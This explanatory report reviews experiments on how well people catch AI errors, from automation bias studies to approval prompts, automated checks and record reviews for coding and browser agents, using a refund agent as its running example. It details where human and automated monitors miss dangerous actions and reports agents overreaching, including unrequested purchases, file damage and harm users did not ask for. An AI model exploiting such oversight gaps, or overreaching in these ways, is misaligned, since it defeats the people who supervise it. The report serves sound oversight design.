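The first part is the number of the agent's errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the number of correct decisions they wrongly reject. Reviewers who catch 65% of the errors and reject 1% of the correct decisions leave about 17 errors a day, slightly fewer than the 20 without review. If they reject 2% of the correct decisions, they leave about 27, which is worse than no review. At a catch rate of 65%, review reduces the number of errors only if the false alarm rate stays below about 1.3%. This calculation treats every error as equally serious, but a retailer might accept several wrongly refused T-shirts to stop one €2,000 fraud.

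Most experiments on the subject concern a single output, such as a mark or a diagnosis, rather than an agent's approval prompts or action records. Their catch rates vary widely, and the reasons why are more useful to a retailer than any average.

### Reviewers compared with people working alone

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that gave some people a machine's help and left others to do the same task alone. In Skitka's simulated flights, 80 undergraduates followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated monitor that told them when to respond. They knew that the monitor could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Even so, they caught only 59% of the events that the monitor failed to report, while students without a monitor caught nearly all of them. Those with the monitor also caught only 35% of its wrong directives.

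The students with the monitor still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others, because the monitor helped them with the 88 events on which it worked properly. Similarly, a retailer's refund decisions might improve after it introduces an agent, while its staff become worse at noticing the errors that remain.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found a similar gap in a simulated medical task. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples and decided whether most cells were dark or light, which determined whether the patient had a fictitious disease. The task required no expertise, and the evidence was in the picture. An AI label above each of the 60 samples was right for 50 and wrong for the ten that were 60% dark and 40% light. In the third experiment, with 243 online participants, people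 working without the AI misclassified 4% of those ten samples. People who saw the AI's label with no warning about it misclassified 35%, so they caught 65% of the AI's errors.

After the researchers switched the AI off, the unwarned group still misclassified 24% of such samples, compared with 6% in the group that had never had the AI.

Students and online participants have little at stake in an invented task, so professionals may behave differently. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each mammogram, an AI suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The sample is small, but the task was close to the participants' daily work.

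### Slips and broken rules

Catch rates also vary within a single task, depending on the kind of error. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people in the United States checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures so that they could control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables from the reports, each with a figure, and was asked whether the figure was correct. The main results cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

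Participants rejected 82% of the figures that contained a wrong digit. They rejected about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, such as the previous year's emissions, but only 31% of the figures that broke a rule about what should count, although the rules were printed on every screen.

Missing knowledge also caused false alarms. One correct figure, from the technology company BlackBerry, looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% of participants accepted it. Beck and colleagues point out that crowdworkers are unlikely to have this knowledge and that experts may perform differently.

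At these rates, the share of the refund agent's errors that reviewers catch depends heavily on the mix of errors. Suppose that eight of the day's 20 errors are misread amounts, six involve the wrong order and six misapply the returns policy. Reviewers who performed like Beck's participants would catch about 13 of them, or 65%. An agent that read documents better but misunderstood the policy might have the same 2% error rate, with two misread amounts, three wrong orders and 15 misapplications of the policy. The same reviewers would then catch fewer than nine errors, or 43%.

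Beck's participants always had the source table in front of them, so none of these rates applies to a reviewer who sees only the amount and order number of the second refund for the torn coat.

Two features of the experiment limit what a retailer can conclude from it. Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures without AI suggestions, so their results do not show how many of the missed errors the AI caused. The participants also had more time than the refund reviewers, spending an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables.

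### Harsh errors and lenient errors

An error's direction can matter as well as its type. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a pupil's exercise that already had a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh for some teachers' exercise, which deserved 8, and too lenient for others', which deserved 2. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the right mark. The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

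The experiment measured how far the teacher's mark was from the right one, not how often teachers caught the error. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points out. With the harsh mark, teachers were an average of 1.39 points out when it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the average gap under the colleague's label. With the lenient mark, the average gap was 1.93 points under the colleague's label and 1.81 under the AI's, and the difference was not statistically significant.

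The AI label therefore made teachers worse at correcting one kind of error and had no detectable effect on the other. Even when the suggested mark was attributed to a colleague, teachers' marks were off by well over a point on average for both kinds of error. Every teacher in the experiment saw a suggested mark before marking the exercise, so the results do not show how much of that error the suggestion caused.

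The label had its clearest effect on teachers under 51, teachers with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those who were confident with technology. Some of the differences between groups are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Even so, they give a retailer reason not to assume that its most technically confident staff will be its best reviewers. If the main result carried over to refunds, reviewers would be slower to overturn a wrong refusal by the agent than one by a colleague, and customers would lose money as a result.

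The teachers were under no time pressure and had a list of correct answers. Real marking is more ambiguous, and Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that this could make people either rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

### People who reject good advice

Some experiments find the opposite problem. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a paid task, and the professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well on it.

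In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the professionals decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. Those who had advice followed it 55% of the time, whether or not the AI was fair. A coin toss would agree with the advice half the time, and the EU Policy Lab (2024), a research unit of the European Commission, concluded that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice".

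The overseers did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, because people overrode its advice in line with their own preferences. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. In interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override. The experiment shows that a reviewer can ignore most of a machine's advice and still fail to correct its bias, but it gives no catch rate because it measured patterns of discrimination across many choices.

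Other hiring research has found much more deference, as in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026). The candidates that reviewers choose between may partly explain such differences. In a University of Washington experiment described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could follow a biased suggestion without passing over a visibly better candidate.

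In three experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is good evidence against a special deference to machines in that setting, but it does not show that participants were good at catching errors, since a person can trust a wrong expert and a wrong algorithm equally. In one of the experiments, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whatever its source, which resembles the Joint Research Centre's finding on nationality.

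People can also give correct advice too little weight. The working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* reports that professional radiologists underweighted an AI's predictions. They also treated the predictions and their own readings as independent evidence, although the two may overlap. Information about the patient's circumstances improved their performance, but AI predictions did not always do so. An interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a similar result with fact-checkers who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone.

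*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and results were better for creating content than for making decisions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical medical system that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. To improve on the system's results, the doctors would need to recognise the cases in which they know better.

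The retailer has the same problem, because few clerks could match the agent's 98% if they decided every request themselves. Review can still help if the clerks know something the agent does not, for example that a supplier has just recalled a batch of coats.

### Why reviewers accept a wrong answer

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the proposed causes of automation bias under users, technical design and organisations. Experiments on single outputs have mostly tested causes related to users, and the evidence for these is uneven.

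One explanation is that accepting an answer saves effort. Beck and colleagues had half of their participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66% for the other participants, in the simplest comparison). Extra work seems to make reviewers less willing to reject anything, right or wrong. The effect was small, but typing a number takes little work. A refund reviewer who must justify each refusal to a manager has a stronger reason to approve.

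Effort cannot be the whole explanation. In Skitka's simulation, students with the automated monitor rated the task as equally difficult and reported trying just as hard as students without it. They also did no better at following the moving target, though they might have if the monitor had freed their attention.

A second explanation is that people have little reason to keep checking a machine that has usually been right. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people given no information about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong labels more often in the second half of the session than in the first. But Beck and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. Three tables may be too few to create a habit, and a refund reviewer sees more than three correct decisions in two minutes.

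Rare errors may strengthen the habit. The Breakthrough Journal essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right* argues that when an error leaves no obvious trace, users get no signal that their judgement is needed. The experiments only weakly test whether rarity has this effect, because their errors were fairly common. Skitka's monitor missed six events in 100 and gave six wrong directives, Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong for one sample in six, and more than half of the last seven figures in Beck's experiment were wrong. The refund agent is wrong once in 50 decisions. If rarity does reduce attention, its reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did.

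The last explanation is that people believe the machine is competent. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI a week before the task. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures, and attitudes predicted performance better than age or sex did. In Skitka's simulation, students made more errors of both kinds if they thought the monitor improved their accuracy or felt it took over some of their responsibility.

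Scepticism can also cause errors. Beck's sceptics rejected more correct figures, though they performed better overall in a task where most of the figures were wrong. With an agent that is right 98% of the time, the same scepticism could cause more errors than it prevents.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers read harshness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, the teachers' ratings of the marker's ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the teachers gave these ratings after marking the exercise and some may have been justifying what they had just done. They also rated the AI as less able than the colleague on average.

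People can follow a machine even when they underestimate its accuracy. Skitka's students thought that the monitor reported about 81% of events, when it reported 94%. Vicente and Matute's uninformed participants put the AI's error rate at 22%, which was slightly too pessimistic, and still followed many of its wrong labels. A reviewer who knows that the refund agent makes 20 mistakes a day still has to work out which decisions are wrong.

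### Remedies and their measured effects

The easiest remedy is a warning, but its effect is unreliable. In their first experiment, with 175 university students, Vicente and Matute told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct. The two statements contain the same information, but only the first produced a clear improvement over saying nothing, and only in the second half of the session. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. A general warning that AI can be biased and make errors helped in the second experiment. In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was on, but it reduced the errors people kept making after the AI was off.

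The Joint Research Centre's researchers also warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed its advice as often as the other group followed the fair AI's. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who worked on the experiment with the Greek teachers, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that telling people that AI can be wrong is not enough. She recommends showing them how and when their own judgement is likely to fail.

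Skitka's second experiment partly supports that advice. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. One group received ordinary instructions, another was told to verify every directive, and a third learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it produces. Only the third group followed significantly fewer wrong directives. The training did not help them notice events the monitor had failed to report, which suggests that reviewers can more easily learn to question a recommendation than to look for a missing one.

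In the same experiment, pairs made as many errors as individuals, although both members had instructions to watch for problems. They worked side by side at one display, and the second member also had arithmetic to do, so the result is weak evidence about the separate checks that Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires for biometric matches.

| Remedy | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell reviewers that 20% of the AI's answers are wrong | Vicente and Matute, first experiment | Catch rate of 87%, against 71% with no information |
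| Tell reviewers that 80% of its answers are correct | Vicente and Matute, first experiment | 80%, not significantly different from no information |
| Warn in general terms that AI can be wrong | Vicente and Matute, second and third experiments | 83% against 70% in the second; 68% against 65% in the third |
| Train people about automation bias | Skitka, second experiment | Rejected 57% of wrong directives, against 36% after ordinary training; no effect on unreported events |
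| Show the word "Verify" beside each directive | Skitka, second experiment | No effect |
| Add a second person at the same display | Skitka, second experiment | No effect |
| Offer a bonus to the most accurate 10% | Beck and colleagues | No effect |

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested whether expecting to justify their performance to someone else reduces people's automation bias. In a larger study in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students accountable for different aspects of a simulated flight. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. A retailer that holds reviewers accountable only for the number of requests they clear should not expect the same benefit.

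By contrast, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers made that comparison afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Professionals may also already have a sense of responsibility that an experimenter can do little to increase. Beck's bonus rewarded accuracy without requiring anyone to explain a decision, and £0.75 for the top tenth may have been too little to matter.

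Another remedy is to have reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the AI's. Agudo and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having participants judge defendants in a simulated court with an AI's support. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when it came before their own judgement than when it came after. The method removes much of the saving from using AI, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. The retailer could reserve it for large claims or for a random sample of cases.

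People often propose giving reviewers explanations of how the AI reached its answer, but the evidence that these help is weak. Vicente and Matute note that some experiments found a benefit, while others found that explanations made people rely on the AI even more. The meta-analysis of 106 experiments found no significant difference in performance between teams with explanations and teams without them. An explanation may still help if it points to something the reviewer can check. In the torn coat case, an alert reviewer who read "no earlier refund found for this email address" would know which search the agent had left out.

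### Making an estimate for a new task

No single catch rate applies to every task. In Beck's experiment, the rate ranged from 31% to 82% with the same people and the same screen. The experiments also measured different things, so an average of their results would have no clear meaning. Skitka and Beck counted errors that people noticed, Goulas measured the distance from a correct mark, and the Joint Research Centre measured agreement and discrimination.

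A better method is to list the errors that the system makes and ask how a reviewer could notice each kind. Several features of the task should then raise or lower the estimate:

- **Evidence on the screen.** The estimate should be high if the reviewer can see a direct contradiction, such as a wrong digit, and close to zero if the relevant record is missing.
- **Knowledge.** Errors that break a rule call for a much lower estimate than slips, unless the reviewer knows the rule well enough to apply it without help.
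- **Independent information.** A reviewer who knows something the system does not can correct it even when it is more accurate overall.
- **The work of rejecting.** Extra steps after a rejection reduce both catches and false alarms.
- **Frequency of errors.** An estimate taken from an experiment with many errors is probably too high for a system that is rarely wrong.
- **Time.** In Beck's experiment, the people who took longest over the whole task caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

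For the refund agent, Beck's rates gave a catch rate of 43% or 65%, depending on the mix of errors. Both figures may be too high, because the agent's errors are rarer than those in the experiment and 29 seconds is less time than the participants took. But trained clerks who know the returns policy should be better than crowdworkers at catching misapplied rules. A cautious manager might plan for a catch rate between 30% and 60%, provided that the case file is on the screen.

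If reviewers caught 30% of the 20 errors a day, they would catch six, and they would reduce the total number of errors only if they wrongly rejected fewer than six of the 980 correct decisions. At 60%, they would catch 12 and would have to wrongly reject fewer than 12. The 30% and 60% rates are planning assumptions, which the retailer can replace with its own figures by testing reviewers on known mistakes hidden among real cases.

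## Estimate how well people supervise an agent at work

The range of 30% to 60% for refund reviewers comes from experiments in which people judged one output at a time. Supervising an agent is harder because it may ask for approval dozens of times in an afternoon, and reading the record of its steps can take longer than doing the task by hand. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings. Most of the evidence concerns programmers, who were the first to use agents widely. Their agents edit files and run commands, and a typical approval prompt shows the command the agent is about to run.

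### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about the company's coding agent, describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the research firm running the sessions recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could happen.

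The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, a separate AI model that reads an action before the agent takes it and allows or blocks it. The check blocked 937, or 89%.

People also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This fits what Anthropic and others call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention because they have to approve so much. The decline may also be partly because testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and so account for more of the later ones. A refund reviewer with 29 seconds per case would reach the fiftieth prompt in 24 minutes.

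There are several reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to other workplaces. Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result when announcing that the check would become the default for most individual and team customers. The testers weren't working on their own code, and some may have assumed that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could come from a few careful people or from many who were occasionally alert.

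The study also gives no false alarm rate for people, which matters because someone who rejected one prompt in seven at random would have matched the testers' catch rate.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The company concedes that for people who carefully approve every action themselves, switching to the check is "arguably a regression".

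### A person and an automated check together

An organisation that already has an automated check needs to know how many more dangerous actions a person would stop. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other figures follow from the totals:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
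| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the check stopped 943 commands, a detection rate of 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone and 13.6% for the testers alone.

The person adds little partly because the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. A second reviewer is most useful when they notice things the first can't. A refund clerk who compares the amount with the order repeats work that software does well, but a clerk who has heard about a new fraud from a colleague may catch a case the software would pass.

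The gain of 0.6 percentage points applies only when people answer every prompt and the check runs separately. If the check handled routine actions and people saw only the doubtful ones, they might read each more carefully. They might also trust the check and become less careful, as Skitka's students did with their automated monitor. The experiment didn't test either possibility because no group worked with the check's help.

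Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This advice is sensible if the review is a separate task, with time to work out what the change would do. The results give little reason to rely on a review that is just one more approval prompt late in a session.

### Good actions that people stop

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake among 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of emails, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

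Thirty-four of the participants had to approve every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a false alarm rate of 5.9%.

This catch rate is more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants knew that their job was to supervise, while the testers were there to write code. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Unwanted actions were also common in Yan's study, at seven in 18. Any of these differences could have helped Yan's participants catch more of them.

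Even so, false alarms would be a serious problem for the retailer. At these rates, reviewers would catch 12 of the refund agent's 20 daily errors but wrongly reject 58 of its 980 correct decisions, leaving 66 errors a day instead of 20. These figures are not a forecast, because people who rarely see a mistake would probably reject fewer decisions, whether right or wrong.

Some of the approvals that Yan counts as failures may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, a step many travellers would welcome. Only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was away.

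Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts, and neither made people more careful. In one group, an AI model allowed eight of the actions and passed the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven. In another group, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40%, although it answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.

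The simulated day had only 18 actions, which may be too few for fatigue to matter, so fewer prompts might still help over a working week. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the other participants, but excluding the late recruits gave a similar result. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, including those who blocked the least.

### Approvals in everyday use

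Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness.

Users respond differently when the agent presents a plan before starting work, and they reject 39% of these plans. A plan describes an approach that the user can compare with what they wanted, while a single command may mean little without the steps around it. The 39% suggests that users give plans more thought than individual commands, but it doesn't measure the share of flawed plans they catch, because they also reject workable plans they don't like.

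Many users stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed it to run any command. Another 43% had allowed it to run any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

Smaller studies suggest why. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only three of 16 participants read permission prompts carefully, while 13 used the "Always Allow" option just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a program called "setup.py" looks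 routine, but approving it authorises whatever the program contains.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own settings and may have used each for different work, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

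### Experienced users

Users can also supervise an agent on the loop, by letting it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that experienced users of Claude Code rely more on interruption. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

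Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action to watching for trouble. The reasons for interrupting partly support that view. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), while 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it.

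These data count interruptions but don't show whether they came in time or how many errors people missed. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who use a product 750 times may also have started out different from those who give up early. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so part of the change may be people adjusting the settings to suit their preferences.

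Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way because people can test code before releasing it. They can't do the same with a refund that has already gone out. Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require approval of every action, since this would create friction without necessarily improving safety. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment with the testers partly supports the argument.

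People who review agents' finished code tend to approve more and comment less as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When an agent proposes a change on the site, a person can approve it, comment on it or ask for corrections. People approved 27.9% of the agents' proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

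Reviewers' approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so general leniency does not explain the change. Nor had the agents' proposals become smaller. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, since the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would also receive more approvals and fewer comments, and they had no measure of code quality. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute mainly to longer queues rather than slower reading.

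### Reading the record afterwards

Even if nobody approved an agent's individual steps, a reviewer can still check them in the agent's record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies for Microsoft Research that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. Its record lists the planned steps, describes each action and includes screenshots of the pages the agent visited.

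In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it while it worked. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to list recipes, and ten of twelve to compare the cost of aquarium tickets and annual passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. Many participants found the record long and repetitive, and several looked at the details only if the final answer seemed odd.

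The second study compared three shorter displays of a finished task. A flowchart showed the steps in order. A "citation" display explained the answer in text with links to the evidence. A "specification" display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per answer |
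|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, which may account for some of these differences. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. In the torn coat case, a flowchart with the step "search for earlier refunds" would also look reasonable, even though the agent had searched only by email address.

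For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

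Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24 (54%). The detailed figures imply that the whole improvement came from two correct answers that participants rejected when using the old display.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at an average of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. One possible cause is that the new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met according to its own record, even when that record was wrong. With only 12 participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger.

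A larger experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), also found people confident about work that contained errors. Its 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic tests, and sometimes contained a silent defect that the tests did not detect. Participants readily found the faults when a test failed. They often missed the silent defects and remained highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread evidence of the problem. For the refund agent, a payment that the bank returns is a visible failure, while a second refund for the same coat is a silent one.

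### Why people stop reading

The causes of automation bias in single decisions, such as effort and trust, also apply when people supervise agents. In interviews, people give further reasons for this bias that come from the volume of the agent's work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests.

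Some interviewees said there were too many requests to read. One said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using a faster tool. Long explanations have a similar effect, and 42% of survey respondents sometimes shorten or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because they are short of time, tired or have too much information.

**Familiarity.** A third of respondents had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Nearly a third paid less attention once an agent had worked reliably several times.

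**Deadlines.** One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work would read nothing, test whether the program ran and release it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A user who reads such a prompt carefully may still not know what will happen.

Reading less is sometimes reasonable. Several of Salerno's interviewees relax when the agent works in an isolated environment where it can do little damage. In the survey, 77% read requests more carefully if they involve writing, deleting or extra system privileges, and 64% do so if a request is unexpected. This works well for actions that look risky, but harmful actions that look routine don't get the extra attention.

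People may also not notice that their attention has slipped. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while the testers' catch rate was only 13.6%, though the two groups and measures differ. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some had knowingly skipped checks on unimportant work, while others realised only later that they had accepted something without evaluating it. One interviewee became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

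Telling people to read more would not solve the problem of volume, since the evidence for one questionable decision may be spread across messages, files and the results of several actions. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI monitors could find the decisions that a person ought to check. One test used 100 real programming sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to identify the decision at issue and the evidence for it. Even with a method that organised the record for them, none of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures. Such a monitor could direct a reviewer to some of the decisions that need checking, but a reviewer who checked only those would miss many others.

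### An estimate for the refund agent

If the retailer sends all 1,000 daily decisions to reviewers as approval prompts, a catch rate of 30% to 60% is probably too high. Reviewers would catch about three of the 20 errors if they performed all day as Anthropic's testers did early on, and one if they performed as the testers did after 50 prompts. At the lower rate, wrongly rejecting a single refund would cancel the benefit.

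Refund reviewers have some advantages over the testers. Reviewing is their main job, they know the returns policy, and the retailer can ask for prompts written in plain language. But a duplicate refund looks like any other refund, so it is harder to spot than the testers' clearly dangerous commands. A cautious manager might plan for 5% to 30% when reviewers face a continuous queue of prompts, and keep the higher range for reviewers who have the case file and several minutes for each decision. Both ranges are planning assumptions.

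Reading the agent's records would take far more time. Microsoft's participants spent an average of 221 seconds on each answer with the new display. At that rate, checking every refund would take 61 hours a day. One person could check a random sample of 50 in about three hours. The sample would contain one wrong decision on average, and if the reviewer caught errors at the participants' rate, they would have a 54% chance of noticing it.

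## Choose the points at which people intervene

A clerk who reads 50 of the refund agent's records each day finds wrong payments only after the money has gone. The retailer can also have people set limits before the agent starts, or watch it and stop it while it runs. The chance of catching the second refund for the torn coat would have depended on where people intervened. Before the agent started, someone could have told it to search for earlier refunds by item, but only if they had foreseen the problem. An operator watching the day's totals would have missed the refund, because one more payment of €180 barely changes them. A reviewer with the case file could have found the earlier refund and declined the payment. An auditor who sorted a month's payments by item would also have found it, but too late to stop the payment.

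### Before the agent acts

Passi and Singh divide steering into configuration and guidance. Configuration sets boundaries, such as which files the agent can open, how much it can spend and which actions need approval. Guidance helps the agent work well within those boundaries and includes instructions, background information and comments on a draft plan. A payment limit in the retailer's software holds even if the agent ignores it, while an instruction to "be careful with large claims" works only if the agent interprets it as intended.

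*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes interviews that three Microsoft researchers held with 17 experienced developers. Many of the developers did part of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. Some kept a file of standing instructions and improved it over time, or kept a list of things the agent must never delete. They also discussed plans with the agent, split large tasks into parts that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote a few lines of code to show what they wanted. Others left the default settings alone. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft and nearly all used agents several times a week, so most people probably do less of this.

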